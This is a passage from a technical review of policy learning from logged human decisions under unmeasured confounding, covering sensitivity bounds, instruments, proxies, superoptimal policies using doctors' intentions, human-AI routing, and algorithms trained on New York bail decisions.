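| Kallus and Zhou | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
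| Hess and colleagues | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

With mild confounding, the standard methods did slightly better because the robust ones were too cautious. With strong confounding, the sharp method did best by a large margin. Both robust methods used the true Γ, which a real analyst would not know. In another test, though, the sharp method still beat the doubly robust method when Γ was set far too high.

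The methods also differ in what they maximise. Kallus and Zhou maximise the worst-case gain over a baseline, while Hess and colleagues mainly maximise the worst-case value. Jin and colleagues show that these aims can lead to different policies, although Hess and colleagues describe them as equivalent. The aims are equivalent only when the gain is bounded loosely, by comparing the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case even for patients whom both would treat the same way.

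Jin and colleagues derive a rule for the worst-case gain when the learner can choose freely for each record. The learner treats if the whole range of possible effects is above zero, doesn't treat if the whole range is below zero, and keeps the baseline action if the range includes zero.

But the doctors' decisions aren't a baseline of this kind, because they depend on facts missing from the record. A policy trained to imitate the doctors from the record would lose that information. Jin and colleagues also address this problem by adding a third option, which is to leave the choice to the doctor. The value of this option for each record is the average logged outcome, E[Y|X = x]. The learner overrides the doctors only if treating everyone with that record, or treating none of them, is better than this average even in the worst case.

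The table applies this rule to the original clinic, where the log does record severity but other hidden facts may exist. It ignores sampling error.

| Γ | Mild patients | Severe patients | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't treat | Treat | 0.720 |
| 1.2 | Don't treat | Treat | 0.699 |
| 1.75 | Leave to the doctors | Treat | 0.657 |
| 2.125 | Leave to the doctors | Leave to the doctors | 0.648 |

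As Γ rises, the learner reverts to the doctors' decisions one patient group at a time. It keeps recommending treatment for severe patients up to a higher Γ because treatment appears to benefit them more.

### How large should Γ be?

We can't determine how large Γ is from the log, for the same reason that we can't use the log to test unconfoundedness. Jin and colleagues call the choice of Γ an unresolved issue that may require knowledge of the particular application.

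A common approach compares the hidden fact with recorded ones. The analyst removes one recorded fact at a time, re-estimates the propensities, and measures how much the odds change. In the hormone data, most facts changed the odds by a factor of less than about 1.2, but age changed them more. Kallus and Zhou therefore suggest protecting against Γ up to 1.2 if nothing as important as age is missing.

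They also recommend checking how a policy trained with one Γ would do in the worst case under another. From this check, they suggest that training with Γ = 1.14 would be safe for confounding up to 1.2. But with the bonus of 0.93, that value falls between two that had opposite results in the trial. Training with Γ = 1.13 led to a loss of 0.08, and training with 1.15 led to a gain of 0.21.

Jin and colleagues used the same approach for Head Start, an American preschool programme for children from poor families. Removing the child's gender gave a Γ of about 1.5, while removing family income gave 3.6, which they adopted. Their method recommended the programme for a disadvantaged group when Γ was 3.6, but for no children when Γ was 1.

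This approach can mislead because recorded facts may be a poor guide to unrecorded ones. If the clinic logged only hair colour and birthday, removing either would hardly change the estimated odds of treatment, and the analyst would conclude that Γ is close to 1, although its true value would still be 2.125. If the doctors had treated every severe patient and no mild ones, no finite Γ would be large enough.

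Choosing the Γ that performs best doesn't measure confounding any better. Hess and colleagues created hidden confounding in data from a randomised stroke trial with four treatment options. They deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. This corresponds to a Γ of about 1.9 if the four options were equally common and half of the patients had above-average blood pressure, but their method did best with Γ = 24.

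Evidence from outside the log can rule out some values of Γ. If a trial found that treating everybody in the clinic whose log omits severity gave a recovery rate of 0.66, then Γ would have to be at least 1.10, because a rate that high is impossible with a smaller Γ. This bound is still far below the true value of 2.125, because a trial measures how much bias the hidden fact caused but not how strongly the doctors responded to it.

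An analyst can avoid choosing Γ by reporting how large it must be to overturn a conclusion. In the clinic whose log omits severity, the apparent advantage of treating nobody disappears once Γ exceeds 1.04. A hidden fact that moved the chance of treatment from 32% to 31% for some patients and 33% for others could be enough. In the original clinic, treating all severe patients beats the doctors for any Γ below 2. To overturn that, a hidden fact would have to move the chance of treating a severe patient from 50% to about 33% or 67%. The doctors could say whether anything missing from the log affected their decisions that much.

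### Instruments

An instrument is something that changes which action the human takes but has no other connection to the outcome. The clinic's rota could be one if staff on some shifts treat more patients than staff on others. Researchers use the assignment of judges to cases in the same way.

*On a necessary and sufficient identification condition of optimal treatment regimes* (Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) lists four core assumptions about an instrument Z, each of which applies among cases with the same record.

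- Relevance: Z is associated with the action.
- Exclusion: Z affects the outcome only through the action, and not, for example, through better aftercare.
- Independence: Z is unrelated to the hidden facts, such as how sick each shift's patients are.
- Positivity: every value of Z sometimes occurs.

The usual estimate divides the instrument's effect on outcomes by its effect on treatment:

(E[Y|Z=1] − E[Y|Z=0]) / (P(A=1|Z=1) − P(A=1|Z=0))

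The core assumptions do not guarantee that this ratio equals the average effect of treatment. Suppose two shifts see the same number and mix of patients, the log omits severity, and the true average effect is 0.06.

| Mild patients treated (first, second shift) | Severe patients treated (first, second shift) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% | 40%, 60% | 0.06 |
| 20%, 20% | 30%, 70% | 0.30 |
| 10%, 30% | 50%, 50% | −0.10 |

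The ratio is an average of treatment effects, weighted by how much the shift changes each kind of patient's chance of treatment. If the shifts differ only in how often they treat severe patients, the ratio is the effect for severe patients. If they differ only in how often they treat mild patients, the ratio has the wrong sign, and a learner would conclude that nobody should get treatment.

A further assumption can solve this problem. If the instrument changes the chance of treatment by the same amount for every hidden type of patient, the learner can use the log to calculate the value of any policy based on the record. In the first row of the table, 13.8% of the first shift's patients were treated and recovered, compared with 27.0% of the second shift's. The first shift treated 22% of its patients, and the second treated 42%. The value of treating everybody is therefore (0.270 − 0.138)/(0.42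 − 0.22) = 0.66, and a similar calculation gives 0.60 for treating nobody. The learner can now conclude that treating everybody is better than following the doctors' decisions.

A weaker assumption is enough to estimate the effect of treatment: the instrument's influence on treatment must be uncorrelated with the effect of treatment across hidden types of patient. Choosing the best action for each record requires only the sign of the effect. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that the ratio gives the right sign exactly when

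E[(τ(x,U)/τ(x)) × (δ(x,U)/δ(x)) | X = x] > 0

where τ is the effect of treatment and δ is the instrument's effect on the chance of treatment. The versions without U are averages over the hidden facts. The condition holds if, for example, patients who would benefit more are also the ones whose treatment the instrument affects more, and the two averages have the same sign.

Even if we know the sign of the average treatment effect, we need to compare the new policy's value with the human's to show that the policy is better. Treatment helps on average in the clinic, but treating everybody would still do worse than doctors who made good use of severity.

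Estimates based on instruments are also imprecise, because they use only the variation in treatment that the instrument causes. With a log of 1,000 patients, the estimate of 0.66 in the first row of the table would have a standard error of about 0.09. Showing that a gain of 0.012 was not due to chance would take around 200,000 patients.

The best instrument is a lottery, such as the one that determined who was eligible in an American job-training study that Jin and colleagues reanalysed. Of the 6,133 eligible people, 65% took part, compared with 1% of the 3,090 others. A standard method that assumed unconfoundedness assigned training to nearly everyone, whereas the rule that requires a guaranteed benefit assigned it to almost nobody when Γ was 1.5 or above.

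Jin and colleagues then used the lottery to choose Γ. Without further assumptions, the instrument gives a range for each person's expected benefit. They picked 2.5, the smallest Γ for which the sensitivity model's bound was at least as pessimistic as the instrument's for 80% of people. This matches one cautious bound to another, but it doesn't measure how strong the confounding was.

### Proxies for the hidden fact

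Sometimes the log contains imperfect evidence of what the human saw. Suppose the clinic stored a blood sample from every patient and a laboratory tested the samples later, but the doctors never saw the results. The result is abnormal for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The log also shows whether each patient's referral letter said "urgent", as it did for 70% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones.

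Adjusting for the blood test as if it were severity removes only part of the bias. It gives 0.645 for treating everybody and 0.636 for treating nobody, so neither policy appears to beat the doctors.

Proximal causal inference uses the two proxies together. Here are the treated patients, grouped by referral letter:

| Letter | Abnormal blood test | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 67.7% | 62.0% |
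| Routine | 45.0% | 65.8% |

The letter has no effect of its own on recovery, so the difference in recovery must come from severity. For each percentage point fewer abnormal tests, recovery is about 0.17 points higher. In the whole clinic, 44% of patients have an abnormal test, slightly fewer than in the routine group. Extending the line to 44% gives a recovery rate of 0.66 if everybody were treated, the correct figure. The same method gives 0.60 if nobody were treated.

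Shen and Cui (2022), in *Optimal Treatment Regimes for Proximal Causal Learning*, describe the general version. Let W be a proxy related to the outcome, like the blood test, and Z a proxy related to the treatment, like the letter. The analyst looks for an outcome bridge, a function b that satisfies

E[Y | Z, A, X] = E[b(W,A,X) | Z, A, X]

The value of a policy π that uses X and Z is then the average of b(W,a,X), with a set to the action the policy would take. In the clinic, b for treatment is 0.733 for a normal test and 0.567 for an abnormal one. At each level of severity, the average of these values over the test results equals the recovery rate under treatment, but the individual values are not the recovery rates of patients with those results.

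The outcome bridge therefore can't evaluate a policy that uses the blood test. Treating only patients with abnormal tests has a true value of 0.684, but averaging the bridge would give 0.79. For such policies, Shen and Cui use a second function, a treatment bridge, which assigns a weight to each combination of Z, A and X so that the weights average to the correct inverse propensities. They also combine the two approaches by choosing, for each X, between a policy that uses Z and one that uses W. The combination is at least as good as either policy alone.

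Once we know severity and the rest of the record, the letter may affect recovery only through treatment, and neither the letter nor the treatment may affect the blood test. Severity must be the only hidden confounder. The bridge must exist, and the proxies must vary enough with severity, a condition called completeness. For example, a letter with two possible values can't distinguish three levels of severity. The analyst can't check completeness directly because the log doesn't record severity.

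Proxies also need a lot of data. In a log of 1,000 patients, the 3.8-point difference in recovery between the two treated groups has a standard error of more than 5 points.

Different hospitals may have different pieces of this evidence. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines instruments and proxies from several datasets to choose a policy for a new setting. The method uses pessimism to account for sampling error, but still requires assumptions about which relationships stay the same across settings.

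### Facts that the log records but the new policy cannot use

A different problem arises if the log records severity but the new policy can't use it. The clinic might want a rule for the front desk, where nobody has examined the patient yet, or the law might forbid using some personal characteristic. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "runtime confounding", from earlier work by Coston and colleagues, for cases where facts that influenced the logged decisions are unavailable to the new policy.

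A natural mistake is to delete the unavailable facts before analysing the log. This turns a recorded confounder into a hidden one and brings back the wrong ranking of the three policies. The correct importance weight is

π(a|x) / h(a|x,u)

The new policy can use only x, but the analyst should still use everything in the log to estimate the human's propensities. To evaluate a policy of treating everybody, the analyst gives each treated mild patient a weight of 5 and each treated severe patient a weight of 2. The 84 recoveries among the mild patients then count as 420 and the 120 among the severe patients count as 240, which gives the correct value of 0.66. If the analyst deleted severity from the log, every treated patient would get a weight of 3.125 and the estimate would be 0.638.

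We can also use the log to measure how much the missing information would help. The best policy that uses severity has a value of 0.72 and the best one without it has a value of 0.66, so examining patients first would lead to 60 more recoveries per thousand. Kim and colleagues estimate this gap by learning both policies on one part of the log and comparing them on the other. They then weigh the gain against the cost of collecting the information.

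## Can the human's own choice be used as evidence?

If the clinic's log omits severity, the doctors' choices still carry some information about it. Severe patients made up 62.5% of those the doctors treated, but only 29% of those they didn't. A new policy can use this information if doctors report what they intend to do before it chooses an action. The best policy that uses both the recorded case and the intended action is the superoptimal policy, which some researchers call a super-policy.

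### A rigged casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, introduced the idea with an imaginary casino that has two slot machines. Which machine a gambler prefers depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking. The casino knows this preference and lowers the payout on whichever machine the gambler is about to choose.

Gamblers who choose between two machines for themselves win 15% of the time on either one. An inspector who assigns gamblers to the machines at random finds that each pays out 30% of the time. Neither dataset gives a reason to prefer one machine. But gamblers who notice which machine they are about to choose, and always play the other one, win 45% of the time.

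A standard learning algorithm that ignored the gamblers' intentions never learned this. Over 1,000 simulated plays, it had about 150 fewer wins than the best strategy. An algorithm that recorded each intention before choosing a machine had 11 fewer wins than the best strategy, and one that also started with data on the gamblers' usual results had about one fewer.

*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2022) applies the idea to medical records. Nobody overruled the doctors when the data were recorded, so each logged action is also the action the doctor intended. An analyst can therefore study the doctors' intentions without having asked about them.

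### Why the combined policy can't do worse

For a case with record x and intended action a′, the superoptimal policy takes the action a with the highest E[Y(a) | A = a′, X = x]. Among cases with record x, the human intends action a′ in a share h(a′|x). The three policies then have these values:

- Best ordinary policy: maxₐ Σₐ′ h(a′|x) E[Y(a) | A = a′, X = x]
- Human: Σₐ′ h(a′|x) E[Y(a′) | A = a′, X = x]
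- Superoptimal policy: Σₐ′ h(a′|x) maxₐ E[Y(a) | A = a′, X = x]

The ordinary policy has to pick one action for everybody with the same record. The superoptimal policy picks the best action for each intention a′. It could still pick the same action for every intention, as the ordinary policy does, or pick a = a′ every time, as the human does. Its value for each record is therefore at least as high as that of the ordinary policy or the human, and averaging over records gives the same result overall.

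The proof holds even if the human is bad at the job. In the casino example, the gamblers' choices are useful because they are consistently wrong.

### Finding the missing average

The log shows how patients fared under the action the doctors chose, but the superoptimal policy also needs to know how the same patients would have fared under the other action. With two actions, an analyst who knows E[Y(a) | X] can work this out. The average outcome if everybody got action a combines the patients who did get it with those who didn't:

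E[Y(a) | X] = h(a|X) E[Y | A = a, X] + h(a′|X) E[Y(a) | A = a′, X]

Here a′ is the other action. Rearranging gives

E[Y(a) | A = a′, X] = (E[Y(a) | X] − h(a|X) E[Y | A = a, X]) / h(a′|X)

In the clinic without severity, suppose a trial has found that treating everybody gives a recovery rate of 0.66 and treating nobody gives 0.60. The patients whom the doctors left untreated recovered at a rate of 0.653, but with treatment the rate would have been (0.66 − 0.32 × 0.6375)/0.68 = 0.671. The patients whom the doctors treated recovered at a rate of 0.638, and without treatment the rate would have been (0.60 − 0.68 × 0.653)/0.32 = 0.488. Treatment is better for both groups, so the superoptimal policy treats everybody.

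Substituting the formula into the comparison gives a simpler rule. The policy should overrule an intention to take action a′ exactly when giving everybody the other action has a higher value than the human's own decisions. The analyst therefore only needs to compare three averages for each record, E[Y(1) | X], E[Y(0) | X] and E[Y | X]. Always doing the opposite of what the human chose has a value of E[Y(1) | X] + E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y | X], because each patient gets the outcome of the action the human did not choose.

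The table gives the values in four examples. The sharper doctors treat 10% of mild patients and 80% of severe ones. In the second casino, also from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, the machines have different payouts. "Action 1" means treatment or the first machine.

| Example | Human | Always action 1 | Always the other action | Opposite of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic without severity | 0.648 | **0.660** | 0.600 | 0.612 |
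| Same clinic, sharper doctors | **0.690** | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.570 |
| First casino | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.300 | **0.450** |
| Second casino | 0.275 | 0.350 | 0.375 | **0.450** |

All of this depends on knowing E[Y(a) | X], which can't be determined from a log with hidden confounders alone. Assuming unconfoundedness would let an analyst estimate it from the log, but would also make the doctor's intention useless, because it implies that patients with the same record have the same expected outcome under each treatment, whatever the doctor intended. An analyst who believes the doctors know something that isn't in the record therefore needs other evidence, such as a trial on the same kind of patients or an instrumental variable.

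The calculation magnifies errors in this outside evidence. An error of 0.01 in the trial's figure for treating nobody becomes an error of 0.03 in the estimate for the treated patients, because they are only 32% of the total.

The algebra fails with three actions. If doctors choose between surgery, medicine and no treatment, a trial and a log together give the average result surgery would have had for all the patients who didn't get it, but not separate averages for those given medicine and those left untreated. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose a different kind of trial, which records what the human intends to do in each case and then randomises the action. Wang and colleagues instead use proxies for the hidden facts, which works with any finite number of actions.

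Trials of this kind also work with two actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the algorithm in the casino paper learned the payouts from going against an intention by doing so. However, these payouts could also have been calculated with algebra.

### Estimates from real patients

Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to data on 13,011 patients whom doctors in British hospitals had assessed for intensive care. The action was admission within four hours, and the outcome was survival for seven days. The record contained age, sex and a score for organ failure. Their instrument was whether intensive care was unusually full.

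| Policy | Estimated survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 0.860 | 0.846 to 0.864 |
| Best ordinary policy | 0.894 | 0.549 to 1.000 |
| Superoptimal policy | 0.911 | 0.817 to 0.954 |

The superoptimal policy has the highest estimated survival rate, but its interval includes the doctors' rate, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement. Its interval is much narrower than the ordinary policy's. One likely reason is that the log records the outcomes of the doctors' choices, so the estimate for a policy that often follows those choices depends less on the instrument.

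The number of free beds isn't evidence about a patient by itself, but it can make the doctor's intention more informative. If doctors admit everybody when there is plenty of space and only the sickest when there isn't, an intention to admit is stronger evidence of severe illness on a busy day. But adding bed occupancy to the policy's inputs left the estimate at 0.911.

Sometimes the data show which choice is better for people with one intention but not which is better for the whole population. Stensrud and colleagues reanalysed a trial in Sumatra that offered vitamin A to young children in some villages. Children in the other villages had no access to it. The supplement raised one-year survival by 0.3 percentage points among children who would take it if offered. Across all children, the effect could be anywhere from −19.5 to +0.5 points, because the trial contained no evidence about how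 the supplement would affect those who refused it.

*Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2025) studies this situation in general. Suppose following the sharper doctors has a value of 0.69, and outside evidence puts the value of treating everybody between 0.60 and 0.67 and of treating nobody between 0.58 and 0.65. We can't tell which of the two is better, but both are worse than following the doctors.

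### When the intention adds something

In Wang and colleagues' example, a human who always matches the hidden fact earns 0.6, and the best ordinary policy earns 0.4. The super-policy earns 1.0 by combining the human's choice with the recorded fact. When the recorded fact is 1, it follows the human. When the recorded fact is 0, matching the hidden fact is a mistake, so it does the opposite of what the human did.

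If the human misreads the hidden fact a share ε of the time, the super-policy's value is |0.7 − ε| + |ε − 0.3|.

| ε | Human | Best ordinary policy | Super-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With ε = 0.5, the human's choice is unrelated to the hidden fact. With ε = 0.4, the choice contains some information, but too little to ever change the best action. The same is true of the original clinic doctors, who respond to severity so weakly that treatment is better whatever they intend.

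Wang and colleagues give exact conditions for a strict improvement when there are two actions. Let τ₁(x) be the average effect of treatment among patients the doctors would treat, and τ₀(x) the average effect among those they would not treat.

- The super-policy beats the best ordinary policy if and only if, for some records that actually occur, the doctors treat some patients and not others, and τ₁ and τ₀ have opposite signs.
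- It beats the human if and only if, for some records that occur, τ₁ is negative or τ₀ is positive.

They also state that it beats both at once only if there are records for which τ₁ is negative and τ₀ is positive, so that the best policy is to do the opposite of the human. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the clinic has two equally large branches with the same mix of patients, and the log records the branch but not severity. The sharper doctors work at one branch and the original doctors at the other. The best policy follows the doctors at the first branch and treats everybody at the second, which gives a value of (0.69 + 0.66)/2 = 0.675. The doctors achieve 0.669 on average and the best ordinary policy achieves 0.66. The combination beats both, even though its rule at neither branch is to do the opposite of what the doctors intend.

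If the best policy is to do the opposite of what the human chose, the reason is worth finding. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the 19th-century physician who noticed that women sent to a prestigious teaching ward were more likely to die of childbed fever. Sending them elsewhere would have helped, but the lasting solution was to make doctors wash their hands after autopsies. Similarly, if using a doctor's intention improves a policy, the clinic could try to find out what the doctor is noticing and record it.

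### Sending each case to the human or the algorithm

At the two branches, the best policy is simply to choose who should make the decisions. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this, in which a router uses the record to send each case to either the human or an algorithm. The human doesn't have to look at the cases sent to the algorithm.

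Gao and colleagues train the router and the algorithm together, because the algorithm that performs best alone may not work best alongside the human. Suppose a very simple algorithm has to give everybody the same action, and there are two equally large groups of patients. Treatment raises recovery by 0.20 in the first group and lowers it by 0.10 in the second. Working alone, the algorithm should treat everybody. But if the doctors already treat everybody, adding that algorithm changes nothing. An algorithm that treats nobody is more useful, because the router can send it only the second group.

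The method can also choose among several people with different strengths, and it sends unfamiliar cases to a human. One version treats a human's consistent choices as a sign of expertise. This can help where the log has no examples of the alternative, but it would preserve a mistake that every doctor makes.

The router can calculate the human's average outcome for any group of cases directly from the log, but it has to estimate the algorithm's. Gao and colleagues base this estimate on inverse propensity weights, so hidden confounders can mislead the router. Without hidden confounders, the best unrestricted policy is at least as good as the human for every record, and routing helps only because a real algorithm is too simple or has too little data to match that policy. If the human used facts missing from the log, there is a stronger reason to keep the human, but it is also harder to know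 which cases the human should handle.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a compromise between routing and asking every time: a hybrid policy that uses the record to decide whether to ask for the human's intention, up to a set limit. For example, a self-driving car might consult its driver for at most 10% of the journey. In their simulation of a shop manager ordering stock, a 10% limit gave only slightly better results than full automation, while a 90% limit gave results close to those of always asking.

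| Policy | When the human has to assess the case | Can it overrule a stated intention? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm | Never | Nobody states one |
| Router | When the router sends it to the human | No |
| Hybrid | Up to a set share of the time | Yes |
| Superoptimal | Whenever the intention could change the action | Yes |

### Following the human at first

Doctors often make several decisions for the same patient, and their advantage over the algorithm may not last. When a patient first arrives, the doctor can see how frail they look, while the log contains little. A few months later, the log also shows how the patient responded to treatment. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) proposes policies that follow the human until switching to an algorithm would improve outcomes, then leave the remaining decisions to the algorithm.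 The switch can come at a different time for each patient.

Suppose patients make two visits that don't affect each other. The doctors score 0.69 at the first visit and 0.65 at the second, while the best algorithm scores 0.66 and 0.72. The doctors' total is 1.34, the algorithm's is 1.38, and switching from the doctors to the algorithm after the first visit gives 1.41. The best initiation regime is never worse than the human or the best ordinary algorithm, because never switching and switching immediately are both options.

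A superoptimal policy that used the doctor's intention at every visit could do even better. But evaluating it would require knowing what doctors intend after an algorithm has overruled them, and an ordinary log contains no such cases. An initiation regime needs intentions only up to the switch.

Even so, a log combined with a standard trial that randomises every decision is not enough to find the best initiation regime, because neither contains patients whose first treatment was chosen by a doctor and whose second was random. Laurendeau and colleagues suggest a trial in which doctors choose each patient's treatments until the patient is randomly selected to enter the randomised part. If the researchers record nothing else about the patients, two decisions with two options each would require seven groups, instead of the four in a standard trial.

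In a test on simulated back pain patients, where higher scores are better, the doctors scored 9.80, the best ordinary algorithm 9.88 and the initiation regime 10.10. In another simulation, which changed how strongly hidden facts affected the response to treatment, the scores were 8.64, 10.55 and 11.23 respectively. The real scale stops at 10, so these results show that the method can work but not how much it would help real patients.

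Some medical practice already resembles an initiation regime. Laurendeau and colleagues describe a 1998 trial of computer-chosen blood thinner doses, in which doctors set the doses for 79% of patients in the computer group during the first three weeks.

### Will the human keep deciding in the same way?

The guarantee for a superoptimal policy assumes that the human's stated intentions mean the same thing as the choices in the log. In Wang and colleagues' example, a super-policy learned from a perfectly accurate human has a value of 1.0. If that human later misreads the hidden fact a fraction ε of the time and nobody updates the policy, its value falls to 1 − 2ε. When ε exceeds 0.3, the super-policy does worse than the ordinary policy, which doesn't need the human.

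A doctor who is asked what they intend to do but can't act on it has little incentive to think the answer through. Laurendeau and colleagues argue that doctors may answer less reliably after an algorithm has repeatedly overruled them, but they don't measure this effect. A doctor who learns that the policy does the opposite of what they say could also get their way by naming the action they don't want.

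People often change their minds while thinking, and the log records only their final choice. The policy should therefore ask for the doctor's choice just before the doctor would act, but before showing any recommendation, since a recommendation could change the answer.

*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. If the policy can only give advice, its value depends on when doctors accept that advice, and a log from before the policy existed has no record of that.

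A clinic that uses such a policy could still let doctors give the treatment they intended to a small, random share of patients. If those patients began to do worse than similar patients in the original log, the doctors' judgement or the mix of patients might have changed.

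## Do algorithms trained on judges' decisions outperform judges?

Bail hearings have become the main real-world test of whether an algorithm can learn from people's decisions and make better ones. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, judges must base this decision on what the defendant would do if released, not on whether they are guilty. Courts record whether released defendants return to court and whether police arrest them again. The best-known algorithm in this research learns from these outcomes instead of imitating judges.

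### Selective labels

When a judge jails a defendant, the bail log doesn't show whether that defendant would have missed court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this situation its name. The other potential outcome is known in advance for every defendant, because someone in jail can't skip a court date.

This problem arises only when the algorithm would release somebody whom the judge jailed, because the log can't show whether that person would have missed court. If the algorithm would jail somebody whom the judge released, the log shows whether that person missed court. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. When the model would have rejected an applicant whom the loan officers approved, repayment data showed whether the officers were right. There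 was no such data when the model would have approved somebody they had turned down, because there was no loan to repay.

One remedy is to assume unconfoundedness, which here means that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of how this assumption could fail, in which judges see gang tattoos on some young defendants and never release them. If the tattoos predict missed court dates, estimates based on the young defendants who were released will make the jailed ones look safer than they are.

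*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the remedy can fail even when the log contains everything the judge saw. If every judge jails everyone with a certain kind of record, overlap fails, and the algorithm has no released defendants with that record to learn from.

### The riskiest defendants in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues had data on 758,027 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set some cases aside for a final check, trained their algorithm on 443,751 others and tested it on 110,938. The algorithm used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race. It combined many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it, a method called gradient boosting.

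Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss court, so the algorithm predicted that too. The paper calls a missed court date a "crime", so its well-known figures for crime in New York measure missed court dates. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court.

For the riskiest 1% of defendants, the algorithm predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges were therefore not releasing a safe minority that the algorithm had misclassified as high-risk.

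This still doesn't prove that the judges made a mistake, because a judge who thinks jail does great harm might release someone they expect to miss court.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Even a judge who rarely jails anyone should jail the riskiest defendants first. We can't see how a single judge ranks defendants, but if judges hear similar cases, we can compare the decisions of lenient and stricter ones.

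In New York, which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working in the courtroom that day. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and found no relation between a judge's leniency and defendants' recorded characteristics. The judge can therefore serve as an instrumental variable. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer.

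Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 miss court. Now suppose an algorithm jails the 100 people with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 900. If 45 of those 100 missed court, then 105 of the remaining 800 did, compared with 120 of the strict judge's 800.

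Researchers call this method contraction because the algorithm only shrinks the group that the lenient judge released. It never releases anyone the lenient judge jailed, so the log contains the outcome for everyone it releases.

The table shows the results in New York, relative to the most lenient fifth of judges.

| | Increase in share jailed (percentage points) | Reduction in missed court dates |
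|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth of judges | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, jailing as many | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| Algorithm, with the same reduction | 2.8 | 9.9% |
| All stricter judges, on average | 13.0 | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, jailing as many | 13.0 | 32.9% |
| Algorithm, with the same reduction | 6.3 | 18.7% |

The stricter judges did worse because they jailed people from the whole range of predicted risk. The second most lenient group of judges could have chosen all the extra people it jailed from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of them came from there.

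Contraction compares strict judges with a combination of lenient judges and the algorithm, since the algorithm keeps all the lenient judges' jailings. If lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden risk, the better results might be due to them rather than the algorithm. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on people whom lenient judges had released, then used it to predict the behaviour of people whom stricter judges had released. The model would have predicted too little risk if the lenient judges had been better at screening out hidden risk, but its predictions were accurate on average. This suggests that lenient judges had no special skill, but the test would give the same result if all judges were equally good at spotting hidden risk.

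The judge must also affect the outcome only through the choice between jail and release. Bail money could violate this condition, because a defendant who has paid a deposit has a reason to return to court. If strict judges set higher bail, the defendants they release might return more often because of the deposit. Kleinberg and colleagues treated each decision as either jail or release, and report that this simplification made little difference to their results.

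### Releasing people whom judges had jailed

Contraction can evaluate only policies that jail more people. To evaluate a policy that would also release some defendants whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes. They ranked all defendants by predicted risk and simulated releasing those with the lowest risk. For each defendant whom a judge had jailed, they used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They used separate data for the predictions and for filling in outcomes, so that the same errors would not appear in both and make the algorithm look better than it was.

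According to the published 2018 version, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. The 2017 working paper gives nearly the same figures. In its simulation, the share of defendants in jail falls from 26.4% to 15.4%.

These numbers depend on the assumption of unconfoundedness. The near-random assignment of judges doesn't justify that assumption, because each judge still chose whom to jail. But it helps limit the error if the assumption is wrong, because the most lenient judges released many people whom other judges would have jailed, and those people's outcomes are in the log.

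Kleinberg and colleagues therefore calculated a worst case in which everybody jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. In that case, the algorithm would still reduce missed court dates by about 14% at the current jailing rate, which is 58.3% of the original estimate. The reduction in jailing would be about 19%, or 44.2% of the original estimate. Gains remain because most of the improvement comes from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and the log contains their outcomes.

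| Finding in New York | What it assumes about judges and defendants |
|---|---|
| Over half of the riskiest defendants whom judges released missed court | Nothing beyond the log |
| Strict judges could have prevented more missed court dates with the same number of jailings | Judges hear similar cases and affect outcomes only through jail or release |
| Missed court dates could fall by 14% in the worst case | The same, and the model's predictions hold for the share of people whom lenient judges release |
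| Missed court dates could fall by 24.7%, or jailing by 41.9% | No hidden confounders |

The simulations also assume that judges would follow every recommendation. The same approach gave smaller gains in a separate set of 151,461 felony cases from 40 large urban counties, where "crime" included new arrests as well as missed court dates. It produced 18.8% less crime at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same crime rate.

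### How many judges make predictable mistakes?

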